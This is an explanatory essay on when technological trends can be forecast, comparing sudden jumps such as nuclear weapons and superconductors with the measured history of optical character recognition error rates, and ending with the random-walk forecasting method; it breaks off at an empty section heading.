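# Forecastable and unforecastable technological trends: optical character recognition compared with sudden technological jumps

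## What makes a technological trend forecastable

Technological forecasting means trying to predict how well a technology will perform, or how much it will cost, at a later date. A common method is to extrapolate from past data. This works well for some technologies. It fails for others when a single invention advances the state of the art more than centuries of earlier work did, because the data up to that year are almost useless for predicting the jump.

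One way to forecast how well optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the image of a page into text that a computer can search and edit, will read printed text in ten years is to compare the errors made by current and earlier programs and extend the trend. The same method, used in 1935 to forecast the power of explosives in 1945, would have missed nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the early explosives at about half the strength of TNT by weight and the best ones before 1945 at about twice its strength, an increase that took roughly a thousand years. Extending that trend for a decade gives an improvement of between 1 and 2 per cent, but the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as their weight in TNT.

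The ministry would have found no warning in the record of explosives. Whether it could have found one elsewhere depends on the year in which someone asks the question.

### Metrics, forecasts and hindcasts

Forecasting a technological trend requires a metric, which is a measure of the technology's progress, such as cost per watt for solar panels or errors per thousand characters for OCR. An extrapolation forecasts a metric by continuing its past trend. The result can depend on which metric the forecaster picks. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, finds an enormous jump in energy per kilogram but no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on prices is weak.

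A point forecast gives a single number, such as "in ten years the program will make two errors per thousand characters." Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, consider such forecasts of limited use unless they are very accurate, and dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the number too seriously. A prediction interval gives the range in which the future value should fall with a stated probability, for instance between one and four errors with a probability of 90 per cent. A library deciding whether to keep its human proofreaders will care mostly about the upper end of that range. Farmer and Lafond also give probabilities for individual price levels, such as a roughly 5 per cent chance, based on data up to 2013, that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

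A forecaster can find out how wide an interval should be by running a hindcast, which means applying the method only to data from before some past date and scoring the forecast against what happened next. A curve drawn through the complete record is a weaker test, because whoever drew it already knew the outcomes, and it usually looks better than it deserves. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts for 53 technologies. Several of the records contain structural breaks, where the trend itself changed, and the resulting errors counted toward the score. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen but are neither large nor common enough to defeat forecasting. This is good evidence about unit cost, the metric they tested, but weaker evidence about physical performance. It is no evidence about a technology that nobody has yet made, because there is no record to test.

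A trend can be forecastable without being an improvement. Over 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no clear long-term direction. Electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive over the decades that Farmer and Lafond compare. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Farmer and Lafond think such long-run differences between technologies tend to persist, even though each rise and fall in price has its own local causes.

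Extrapolation can also be more accurate than experts' judgement. According to an article by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Levy asked participants in the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. One named the right year, 1997. Thirteen guessed between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight guessed some year from 1998 to 2056, and one answered "never". Chess programs had by then improved regularly for two decades, and forecasters who simply continued the trend were almost exactly right. This is one success, chosen after the event, so it is weak evidence for extrapolation in general, but it does show that insiders can overlook a regularity in their own field.

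### Why the charts are logarithmic

Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, because many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. By Farmer and Lafond's figures, solar modules became about 10 per cent cheaper annually from 1980 to 2013. At that rate, a module that starts at 100 dollars costs 90 dollars after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The yearly saving shrinks in dollars although the percentage fall stays the same. A logarithmic axis shows this steady fall as a straight line, whereas on an ordinary axis the curve flattens towards zero and a reader could easily think that progress was slowing.

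The algebra is short. If the cost after *t* years is

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt),

where p(0) is the starting cost and μ the yearly rate of change (about −0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent), then taking logarithms of both sides gives

log p(t) = log p(0) + μt,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope μ. Extrapolation then amounts to laying a ruler along the points.

The same scale suits OCR. A fall from 20 errors per thousand characters to 10 covers the same distance on the chart as a fall from 2 to 1, and both halve the number of corrections a proofreader has to make.

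A logarithmic chart also shows when the percentage growth rate is changing, because the line bends. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plots the computing power that 1,000 dollars would buy from 1900 onwards, and the line curves upward. Computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. A forecast that extended a straight line from the earlier decades would therefore have been too low.

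### Three ways to depart from a trend

The simplest departure from a trend is a one-time step, in which a single advance lifts the metric to a new level and progress then continues at the old pace. The forecaster can shift the trend line and keep its slope. Real cases seldom follow this pattern exactly. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but Grace notes that, on many measures, nobody built a larger one for some forty years.

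A change in growth rate is a lasting change in the speed of progress, so shifting the trend line without changing its slope does not correct the forecast. Superconductors, for example, carry current without resistance only below a certain temperature. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the highest such temperature for any known material rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Over a decade, the old rate adds about 4 kelvin and the new one 57. A jump and a change in rate can also happen together, and nobody can tell them apart on the day of the announcement. The 1987 material was far above the old trend line and also began the period of faster growth. Grace suspects that this is common, and that the visible jump is often just the beginning of a new rate. The change in rate can matter more than the jump.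 The aeroplane that set the speed record in 1956 was only 19 years ahead of trend, but the record went from rising by 16 miles per hour a year to rising by 129.

The third departure, in which a technology finds a use that the metric never covered, does not show up on the chart. Moravec mentions that post offices came to sort mail with programs that read handwriting, a relative of OCR that had developed along similar lines. Error rates on clean printed pages could have stayed exactly on trend through those years, and a planner who extrapolated them correctly would still not have known when machines would be able to read envelopes.

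### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted. To compare jumps in ships, explosives and superconductors in a common unit, it measures how many years early the progress came.

In AI Impacts' example, the best value of some metric was 600 units five years ago, and progress had been 2 units a year. A new development now raises it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Equivalently, the new value is 190 units above the 610 expected from the trend, which is 95 years of progress. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

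A discontinuity measured in years depends on how fast the same technology was already improving, so a jump of a given size counts for fewer years in a faster-moving technology. If the price of solar modules halved overnight, at a trend of 10 per cent a year, the discontinuity would be less than seven years and AI Impacts would not record it. The same halving would count for almost 700 years in a technology whose cost had been falling by 0.1 per cent a year. Nuclear weapons score about 7,000 years partly because chemical explosives had improved so slowly. The number of years is therefore a poor guide to how much a jump matters.

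The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve the analyst fits. If the 600 units in the example had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, instead of by a fixed 2 units, the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to about 81. The choice of curve matters far more for the *Great Eastern*, which was around 400 years early against an exponential trend in the size of British warships. A hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, fits the warships better and makes the ship only 11 or 13 years early, depending on how one measures size. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study of similar cases, concludes that a point is a discontinuity only relative to some model of the past data.

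AI Impacts deals with this by keeping a narrower category, the robust discontinuity, which departs from a past trend so clear that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. AI Impacts acknowledges that this classification rests on judgement, but it removes some dubious cases. For example, Egypt's Meidum pyramid comes out more than 1,000 years ahead of trend in height. Grace does not count it as robust because the even more startling Pyramid of Djoser had come just before it and left no clear trend to depart from.

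### Impossible to extrapolate, yet possible to foresee

Extrapolating from a metric's past values misses a discontinuity by definition, but a forecaster may still be able to predict one using other information. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* makes a similar distinction for AI, between extrapolating from past capabilities and reasoning from first principles about what a task requires.

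A jump in one trend can sometimes be forecast from a second trend. In 1945 the fastest aeroplane able to carry a weapon across the Atlantic averaged 288 knots. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which travelled at about 10,000 knots. This was about 500 years ahead of the trend set by ships and aeroplanes, so extrapolating that trend would not have predicted it. But a ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, so the distance it must cover determines the speed it must reach. Grace calculates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Rockets were also gaining speed faster than aeroplanes, so someone who followed rockets could have predicted that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump once they had the range to cross it. Grace presents this as a forecast that was possible at the time, but names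 no one who made it.

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, gives the example of heating water. Water at 150° Fahrenheit shows no sign of bubbling, so a record of bubbles up to that moment would be all zeros. A thermometer that has climbed from 70° to 150° is much more informative, provided one knows that water boils at 212°. He makes the same point about January 2020, when COVID-19 had closed few offices but case counts were already growing exponentially. This kind of foresight requires both a steady underlying trend and a reason to believe that something will happen when the trend reaches a particular level. For a new technology, such a reason is often missing.

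Theory can make a forecast possible when there is no trend to extrapolate. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, two physicists in Britain estimated that a uranium bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Nobody had built one, and the record of chemical explosives was no help. The first bombs were roughly twenty times more powerful than the estimate, a large error but a tiny one compared with the error from extrapolating the power of chemical explosives.

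The official in 1935 could not have done the same calculation. Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented the idea the next year, but according to the Nuclear Museum, scientists did not yet know which elements would sustain one. They did not discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible a few years before their use. The jump could not be extrapolated from past trends at any point in this period, but within about five years it went from practically unforeseeable to calculable.

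Theory can also mislead forecasters. Physicists thought the accepted theory of superconductivity, which dates from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but the material discovered in 1987 superconducts at more than 90. A forecaster who trusted the theory would have been even more confident that the slow trend would continue, and would have made a worse forecast as a result.

OCR, by contrast, looks like a technology that can be forecast by extending its past trend. Moravec's evidence for this is that good programs for reading print appeared at the end of the 1980s, when widely available computers reached 10 million instructions per second, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed once computers passed 100 million. If reading ability follows computing power, it should improve as regularly as computing power does. MIRI's 2013 article gives a reason for doubt.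 Progress in software seemed to come in fits and starts, and chess was the only possible exception its author knew of among trends lasting several decades. Because OCR is software, its progress may also have been uneven. Moravec's two milestones fit a smooth decline in errors and two abrupt improvements with very little in between equally well, and only a series of measured error rates can show which occurred.

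## How optical character recognition improved

Machine reading of documents became a practical idea during the Second World War. *Optical Character Recognition* (Robertson, 1971) traces the idea to American experience with wartime computers, which processed data much faster than operators could copy it from documents onto punched cards or tape. Early machines read only print in fixed formats. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) dates a revival of interest to the late 1980s, when cheaper electronic images and faster computers encouraged researchers to try ordinary printed pages and handwritten forms.

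The methods have changed several times since then. Error rates on clean print have fallen substantially, but there are large gaps in the measurements, and one well-known program barely improved on the same pages in 18 years.

### The steps in reading a page

*A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (Borovikov, 2004) describes the stages of a conventional OCR program. A scanner turns the page into a grid of dots, commonly 300 to the inch. The program usually converts the dots to pure black and white, finds the blocks of text, and divides them into lines, words and single characters. A classifier then matches each shape to a letter, digit or punctuation mark and gives the match a confidence score. Finally, the program checks the result against a dictionary or other information about the language, which may correct "tbe" to "the".

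A mistake in one stage causes mistakes in the next. The program may treat two touching letters as one shape, or a letter with a gap as two. *The Fourth Annual Test of OCR Accuracy* (Rice, Jenkins and Nartker, 1995) found that broken and touching characters were a very common source of error in every kind of document tested.

Later programs reduced this problem by revisiting earlier decisions. Hewlett-Packard developed Tesseract, which is now free software, between 1985 and 1995. It first splits text at the natural gaps between shapes. If the classifier gives a shape a low confidence score, the program cuts the shape and checks whether the pieces make a better word. Tesseract also learns each document's typeface. Once it has recognised three examples of a letter with high confidence, it uses them as models for the rest of the text. Smith reports in *History of the Tesseract OCR Engine* that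 this typically removes 30 to 60 per cent of the errors on a long enough document.

### From templates to whole lines

The oldest way to classify a character is template matching. The program stores a picture of every character, lays each one over the unknown shape, counts the matching dots and chooses the character with the most. This works for a typeface the program has stored, but a new typeface or a faint stroke changes many dots at once.

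Another approach describes characters by their structure. Borovikov's example is a "P", which has a vertical stroke and a curved stroke at the upper right that encloses a hole. Such descriptions work across typefaces, but a small break in the ink can open the hole, so that the description no longer matches. Tesseract's developers began with structural features, found them unreliable on damaged pages, and switched to tiny fragments of each letter's outline. The program checks that the fragments in a shape fit a candidate letter, and also that all the parts of that letter are present in the shape. Without the second check, it could mistake a "c" for an "e", because almost every part of a "c" also occurs in an "e", which differs by having a crossbar.

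By the early 1990s, classifiers that learned from labelled examples were more accurate than hand-written rules. In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared many systems on single handwritten characters. Wilson and colleagues report that the purely rule-based systems were uniformly less accurate than those using machine learning or statistical models. The trained classifiers still needed an earlier stage to split the text into characters.

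Recurrent neural networks made it unnecessary to cut a line into separate characters before recognizing them. A recurrent network moves along the image of a whole line, one thin vertical slice at a time, and carries information from earlier slices forward. The usual type, long short-term memory (LSTM), can keep this information over many slices. For each slice, the network gives a probability to every possible label, which is either a character or a "blank". To turn a sequence of labels into text, the system merges repeated labels and then removes the blanks, so "c c – a a – t" becomes "cat", where "–" is a blank. A blank between two identical letters keeps them separate, so "l – l" becomes "ll".

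Many sequences reduce to the same text, because a letter may cover three slices or five. The training method, connectionist temporal classification, adds up their probabilities:

P(text | image) = Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t),

where π runs over every sequence of slice labels that reduces to the text, and p_t(π_t) is the network's probability for that sequence's label at slice t. Training adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct text. People therefore only need to supply images of lines with their transcriptions, and nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

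Networks also made the conversion to black and white optional. *Binarization free OCR for historical documents using LSTM networks* compares networks trained on grey images of old German print with networks trained on black-and-white versions. The grey images gave error rates 25 per cent lower at low resolution and 12.5 per cent lower at high resolution. Rice and colleagues had already found in 1995 that grey images reduced errors by 10 to 40 per cent, although one program did much worse with them on newspapers, possibly because print showed through from the back of the page.

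Vision-language models, networks trained on both images and text, combine still more of the stages. One part of the model turns the page image into lists of numbers, and a language model then writes the text piece by piece, using both the image and what it has already written. The model can put columns in order and reproduce a table without a separate layout program.

Researchers did not generally foresee these changes of method by studying OCR errors. According to Borovikov, one group that had catalogued such errors in detail expected further progress to come from combining many techniques, and thought a single new principle less likely. That forecast was partly wrong, since recurrent networks replaced both cutting words into characters and designing features by hand with one training method. But combining techniques still helped. *Calamari* (Wick, Reul and Puppe, 2020) describes a program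 that puts layers for detecting local shapes in front of an LSTM and has five separately trained networks vote on each character. The votes include each network's confidence, so one network that gives "l" a very high probability can outweigh two that rate "I" only slightly more probable.

### How to count the errors

The character error rate is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would correct the machine's text, divided by the number of characters in the true text:

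CER = (I + D + S) / N.

Suppose the page has "the cat sat", which is 11 characters including spaces, and the program produces "tne cat saat". Correcting it takes one substitution and one deletion, so the character error rate is 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Character accuracy is 100 per cent minus this rate, or about 82 per cent. Wick and colleagues instead divide by the length of the longer text, which gives 2/12. The difference is tiny for good output but matters when a program adds a lot of text.

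Word accuracy is the percentage of words in the true text that the program reproduces correctly. In the example it is only one in three. On business letters in 1995, the Hewlett-Packard version of Tesseract had a character accuracy of 98.14 per cent and a word accuracy of 96.8 per cent. If errors fell independently on characters, that character accuracy would leave only about 91 per cent of five-letter words correct. But errors tend to cluster in the same damaged words, and some affect only spaces or punctuation, which the word score ignores.

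Published error rates often count different kinds of errors. Smith gives Tesseract a character error rate of 0.47 per cent on English books in 2013, but this counts only substitutions and excludes errors in spacing and page layout. The word error rate on the same books was 6.4 per cent, which includes layout errors and is affected by mistakes in the reference text. Neither figure can be used to extend the 1995 series, although the character error rate is about a quarter of Tesseract's 1995 scores.

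### The Las Vegas tests

The best early series of test results comes from the Information Science Research Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which tested OCR programs every year from 1992 to 1996. Vendors submitted their latest versions, and the institute ran them all on the same page images without human help. For the fourth test, four typists independently entered the text of every page, and the institute reconciled their versions into a reliable transcription.

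The best character accuracy fell over the first three annual tests, from 99.77 per cent in 1992 to 98.14 in 1993 and 97.51 in 1994, according to ExperVision's *Annual Test of OCR Accuracy by DOE & UNLV*, a page published by one of the competing vendors. The error rate therefore rose more than tenfold, from 0.23 to 2.49 per cent, probably because the pages became harder. The institute used a new and larger sample of scientific and technical documents in 1993 and added articles from popular magazines in 1994. A forecaster who extrapolated these error rates would have expected OCR to get steadily worse.

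The institute's tests show progress only where it reused the same pages. Rice and colleagues could compare three vendors' programs on the magazine articles between the third and fourth tests, whose deadlines were eleven months apart. Programs from Caere and Xerox Imaging Systems made 27 to 28 per cent fewer errors than their predecessors, while Recognita's made 6 per cent more. The ExperVision ranking for 1994 also fits the results on these articles. It gives Caere's OmniPage an error rate of 3.17 per cent, which a reduction of 27 or 28 per cent would bring to about 2.3 per cent, roughly the level of the best programs on the magazine pages in 1995.

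A fall of 27.5 per cent a year halves the number of errors in a little over two years. Part of the fall may come from a change in how the institute counted errors. Its older algorithm overestimated them by 5 to 10 per cent, and the fourth test used an exact one. If the institute did not recount the earlier results, the real improvement was between 20 and 24 per cent. The rate is also based on just two programs over one year, and a third program's errors increased.

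The number of errors depended on the program, the condition of the page and the scanning resolution. In the 1993 ranking, the worst of the eight programs made almost three times as many errors as the best, a gap that would take more than three years to close with errors falling by 27.5 per cent a year. In most of the 1995 samples, the worst fifth of the pages held 50 to 60 per cent of all errors, and among the scientific and technical documents it held 70 to 80 per cent. Scanning at 200 dots per inch instead of 300 raised the number of errors by about half on business letters and tripled it on Spanish newspapers, while scanning at 400 brought little or no benefit.

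### A hindcast on the 1995 pages

Tesseract allows a comparison over a longer period, because its developers kept testing later versions on the pages from 1995. Hewlett-Packard had entered a research version that year, and Rice and colleagues placed it among the three most accurate programs. Tesseract's documentation compares that result with those of later versions on business letters, scientific documents, magazines and newspapers, all scanned at 300 dots per inch. The table shows totals for the four samples.

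| Version of Tesseract | Character errors | Change since 1995 | Words missed | Change since 1995 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1995 test | 63,783 | | 15,969 | |
| 2.00 | 57,457 | −9.9% | 15,708 | −1.6% |
| 2.04 | 58,159 | −8.8% | 15,732 | −1.5% |
| 3.01 | 527,174 | +726.5% | 30,344 | +90.0% |
| 3.02.02 | 63,542 | −0.4% | 15,398 | −3.6% |
| 3.04.01 | 107,055 | +67.8% | 22,590 | +41.5% |

The hindcast starts with the magazine pages, on which the 1995 version made 15,043 character errors. If errors had kept falling at the early rate of 27.5 per cent a year, about 46 would have remained after 18 years. At a more cautious rate of 20 per cent a year, about 270 would have remained. Version 3.02, current when Smith described the program in 2013, made 14,367 errors, so a forecast of no change would have been within 5 per cent of the actual count.

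The extrapolation failed badly, but not only because OCR is difficult. Hewlett-Packard stopped work on Tesseract, and the program went undeveloped for ten years. If we count only the roughly six years after its release as open-source software, the forecast is still about 2,200 errors, less than a sixth of the actual number. The developers also worked on other things in those years, including dozens of new languages. An early rate of progress can end simply because people stop working on the problem or start working on a different one.

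The setbacks in the table are also much larger than measurement noise. Compiling the same version of the code with different software changed the total number of character errors by up to about 2.5 per cent. Version 3.01 made more than eight times as many character errors as the 1995 program but missed less than twice as many words. One likely cause is that it added a lot of stray text, which raises the character error rate without affecting the words it read correctly.

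Tesseract was not the best program available in 2013. Smith wrote that it was catching up with commercial products again, so those products had presumably improved more. No comparable public series tracks the commercial products on the Las Vegas pages after the annual tests ended, but indirect evidence suggests that their progress was slow at times. Keypoint Intelligence, a company that tests office products, found no significant change over several years in the overall character accuracy of leading products from ABBYY, Nuance and IRIS. A 2012 research system that combined a neural network with an older statistical method had an error rate of 1.6 per cent on a subset of the Las Vegas pages. That was better than the open-source programs it was compared with, but still within the range of Tesseract's 1995 error rates on the four samples, 1.3 to 2.5 per cent.

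### Faster progress on printed lines

Recurrent networks brought much lower error rates on a different test set, UW3, a University of Washington collection of text lines from English scientific and technical reports. In 2013, an LSTM system had a character error rate of 0.6 per cent on UW3. By 2020, Wick and colleagues had reached 0.155 per cent with one kind of network and 0.11 per cent by combining the votes of five networks.

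A fall from 0.6 to 0.11 per cent in seven years is about 21 or 22 per cent a year. The cautious version of the Las Vegas rate, 20 to 24 per cent, applied to the 2013 result, would have predicted 0.09 to 0.13 per cent for 2020. The forecast is right, but it is weak evidence that the trend was steady all along, because the two systems divided UW3 into training and test lines differently, two points cannot show whether the fall was smooth, and the same rate had failed completely for Tesseract between 1995 and 2013.

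Error rates again differed widely between programs at the same date. Wick and colleagues trained the same arrangement of network layers in three programs on the same lines of text. The error rate was 0.155 per cent in their own program, Calamari, 0.397 per cent in Tesseract 4 and 0.502 per cent in OCRopus 3. They attribute the differences to training settings. A forecaster who had only the OCRopus result would have concluded that the technology had barely improved since 2013.

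Smith's advice on testing gives another reason to be careful with UW3. He considers it cheating to test a program meant to read any typeface by randomly dividing one collection into training and test sets, because the same typefaces will appear in both. In the comparison above, the training and test lines both come from UW3, so the low error rates apply to text much like the networks' training text, whereas the Las Vegas programs had to read pages their makers had never seen.

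The remaining errors on UW3 also come mostly from unusual lines. Calamari read 97 per cent of the lines without a mistake, and the worst 0.1 per cent of lines contained a fifth of its errors. Some of those lines included part of the line above or below, or had lost their first few letters when the page was cut into lines. A better classifier cannot restore letters that are missing from the image. Further progress on this test would therefore be weak evidence of how well a program reads clean print.

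### Historical print

Low error rates depend heavily on the material, as tests on old books show. Wick and colleagues trained Calamari on nineteenth-century German novels in Fraktur, a black-letter typeface, and it had an error rate of 0.18 per cent on eight other novels. This result is stronger than the one on UW3 because the test books were new to the program.

Wick and colleagues then tried the models trained on UW3 and on the German novels on three books printed between 1476 and 1499. The models got up to half of the characters wrong, because the old type has different letter shapes and extra characters, and spelling varies even within one book. Training on only 50 transcribed lines from each book brought the error rate to about 10 per cent for two of the books. Starting from the German model instead of from scratch lowered it further, and so did voting. They say that getting below 2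 per cent on early printed books requires a model trained for the particular book or typeface.

A single average for "historical print" would hide most of this variation. Even within Fraktur, the 2013 LSTM system had an error rate of 0.15 per cent on one book and 1.47 per cent on another. A library planning to scan a collection would learn more about the error rate to expect by transcribing a few of its own pages and testing the software on them than by looking at the best published score.

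### Handwriting and isolated characters

Handwriting is the clearest case of good laboratory results that did not carry over to real documents. In NIST's 1992 comparison, systems classified images of single handwritten characters. Wilson and colleagues report that more than half of the vendors had error rates below 5 per cent for digits and below 20 per cent for lower-case letters. In 1994, NIST asked participants to read handwritten answers about industry and occupation on 1990 US census forms, and they got between 40 and 80 per cent of the fields wrong.

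Some of the gap arises because errors on single characters add up over a whole answer. If a program reads each character correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 40 per cent of ten-character answers. The census forms also required the programs to separate letters that ran into each other, and some of the images came from poor microfilm. Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between the results of the many organisations that took part in both tests. If accumulated errors were the whole explanation, the best systems on single characters should also have done best on the forms.

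The best system could reduce its error rate on the forms to 6.3 per cent by leaving half of the fields for people to read. This could still save a census office a great deal of typing. Postal machines had an easier task, because addresses follow a predictable format and only a limited set of them is possible. Borovikov reports that typical mail readers in 2004 processed 12 letters a second with an error rate below 2 per cent.

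There is a longer series of results for MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits made from NIST's collections. Its test set has 10,000 images, each of one centred digit. The best published error rate was about 0.7 per cent in 1998, 0.4 per cent in 2003 and 0.23 per cent in 2012. Extending the trend from the first five years to 2012 predicts an error rate of about 0.15 per cent, or 15 wrong digits instead of the actual 23. This prediction was too optimistic, but far closer than the one for Tesseract.

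Of these series, MNIST gives the best support for steady progress, but it is also the task least like reading a page, because it contains no lines to find, no joined letters and no words. At an error rate of 0.2 per cent, a method makes only 20 errors on the whole test set, so a few ambiguous digits can change the ranking of methods. Wilson and colleagues had warned in 1996 that lower error rates require larger tests, and that a perfect result mainly shows that the sample was easy. No similar series runs from the census forms of 1994 to current systems for handwritten pages.

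### Harder pages and more languages

Part of the progress in OCR is that people now use it to read more kinds of material, which an error rate on a fixed set of pages cannot show. Most of the scores in the Las Vegas tests came from pages on which people had already marked the blocks of text and put them in order. The institute also left out equations, advertisements and labels inside figures. When programs had to find the text themselves, they had trouble with magazines that had elaborate layouts and with tables that looked like columns of ordinary prose. Even if programs had become much better at handling layout, their character accuracy on marked blocks would have stayed the same.

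Tesseract could read only English until 2007. By 2013 its developers were testing it regularly on around 30 languages. Smith reported character error rates below 0.7 per cent for English, Italian and Russian, 2.5 per cent for simplified Chinese, 6.4 per cent for Hindi and 21.3 per cent for Thai. Adding a new language could therefore worsen the average error rate even though it made the program more useful. The test sets ranged from 271 million characters of English to 190,000 of Thai.

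Some new methods helped with some scripts before others. An add-on to Tesseract that used a neural network worked well for Arabic and Hindi, but Smith found it disappointingly slow and inaccurate for European languages. People had already worked for decades on details of English text such as italics, quotation marks and text over pictures. For that reason, he describes English as the hardest language in which to match the state of the art, although reaching 90 per cent accuracy is easy.

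When people began photographing documents with their phones, OCR programs had to read another kind of image. Dropbox's *Creating a Modern OCR Pipeline Using Computer Vision and Deep Learning* explains why the company built its own OCR for these photographs. Commercial software was designed for images from flatbed scanners, whereas users' photographs had shadows, blur, reflections and curved or crumpled paper. A program that read scans very well could therefore have read the photographs poorly.

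Benchmarks for vision-language models reflect these wider demands. OmniDocBench, for instance, scores formulas, tables and reading order as well as words. Its results help compare current systems, but they are not comparable with the character accuracies of 1995. No test of whole pages, including their layout, covers the entire period from template matching to vision-language models.

### The fall in cost

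The cost of OCR has fallen even more obviously than its error rate, but there are fewer measurements of it. In the 1960s, IBM built the IBM 1975 page reader for the US Social Security Administration. It cost over three million dollars. In the 1995 test, most of the programs ran on ordinary personal computers with 8 megabytes of memory. Tesseract has been free to use since its open-source release.

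These prices do not give a yearly rate of decline, because the IBM machine included equipment for moving and scanning paper, whereas Tesseract is only software, and a price of zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic chart. A proper series would give the cost per page at a fixed level of accuracy, including scanning, computing and correction, but no such series connects the IBM machine with current software. Even in the 2010s, OCR was not free for everyone. Dropbox paid per scan for its licensed software and expected significant savings from replacing it.

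Correction can cost more than the OCR itself. A page of 2,000 characters has 40 errors at 98 per cent accuracy and 10 at 99.5 per cent, and a person has to find them before fixing them. Rice and colleagues measured this trade-off with a figure for throughput, which subtracts a penalty for each error:

throughput = (characters − P × errors) / seconds.

With no penalty, the formula gives the raw speed. With a penalty of 10 characters per error, a program with 98 per cent accuracy loses a fifth of its speed, and one with 99 per cent accuracy loses a tenth.

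Some of the gain in accuracy came from using more computing power on each page. Smith recalls that Tesseract was about ten times slower than commercial programs in the mid-1990s. By 2013 its speed was comparable, because the commercial programs had become slower as they became more accurate. More computing power also helped developers find their mistakes. One early test of Tesseract on 80,000 images took about 400 days of processor time, whereas by 2013 Google could test it on about 1,500 books in half an hour. This fits Moravec's view that reading ability follows computing power, but the relationship is not exact, since Tesseract's results stayed flat for a long time while computers were improving rapidly.

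### Text that was never on the page

Older OCR programs usually make obvious errors, such as confusing "l" with "1", dropping a space or turning a stain into a row of symbols. A proofreader can often spot these without looking at the original. The programs in the 1995 test also marked characters they had identified with low confidence. Rice and colleagues found that an editor could correct 20 to 45 per cent of the errors by checking marked characters that made up 0.5 per cent of the text.

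Vision-language models can also produce fluent text that is not on the page. When a passage is faint or missing, the model may write a sentence that suits the context. It may also silently correct a misspelling, replace an unusual name with a common one, or skip or repeat a paragraph. These errors occur because the model chooses each piece of text based partly on the image and partly on what is likely to come next. When the image gives little information, the model relies more on what is likely.

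Earlier programs had a mild form of this problem. Those that used dictionaries could replace a rare word with a common one, and Smith reports that English OCR is most accurate when developers reduce the influence of the language model. Recurrent networks learned some spelling patterns from their training text without a dictionary, but in one study such a network used at most about five characters of context. A vision-language model can draw on the whole page and everything it learned in training, so it can complete a sentence or fill in a plausible table row.

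The usual scores measure these errors inconsistently. If a model reads a 2,000-character page perfectly and then adds an invented sentence of 100 characters, its character error rate is 5 per cent. Its word accuracy, as Rice and colleagues define it, is still 100 per cent, because every word on the page appears correctly in the output. If instead the model changes a payment of 1,400 dollars to 1,700, the character error rate is only 0.05 per cent, although the mistake may be much more serious.

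A dictionary check will not catch an invented sentence, because all its words are real. Comparing the output of two programs can catch it, but only if the programs make different mistakes. Even a helpful correction can cause problems for historians, who may want to study the original spelling. They may prefer a program that makes more errors, if those errors are easy to see, to one that makes fewer errors that read like the original text.

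## How to extrapolate a steady trend, and how far to trust it

The OCR records cover too few programs and years to show how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Cost records are longer and more numerous, and Farmer and Lafond used them to work out how quickly the error of a simple extrapolation grows. Their method assumes the generalised Moore's law, in which each technology's cost falls by a steady percentage, at a rate that differs between technologies. Gordon Moore of Intel had predicted only that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, but other researchers later found exponential trends in many products unrelated to computing.

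### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond describe the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, with the equation

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm, and n(t) is a random shock that differs from year to year. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the volatility. A forecaster estimates both numbers from the last m yearly changes. The estimated drift is the average of those changes, and because all the costs in between cancel out, it depends only on the first and last:

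μ̂ = [y(t) − y(t−m)] / m.

An unusual price in either of those two years therefore tilts the whole forecast. The forecast for τ years ahead is

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂τ.

Converting this back from logarithms gives the median cost, which the true cost is as likely to exceed as to fall below.

Suppose a device costs 100 dollars in the first year and 88, 82, 70, 66 and 60 dollars in the following years. Its cost has fallen by 40 per cent over five years, so the forecast for five years later is another 40 per cent lower, or 36 dollars. The estimated drift is about −0.10 and the estimated volatility about 0.04.

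A more familiar method is to fit a straight line through all the points on a logarithmic chart and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. Suppose a product that costs 100 dollars normally gets 10 per cent cheaper each year, but a new manufacturing process brings it down to 80 dollars instead of 90. Extending the old line gives a forecast of 81 dollars for the following year, while the random walk starts from the new price and gives 72, which makes more sense if the manufacturer keeps the new process. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

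### How large the error should be

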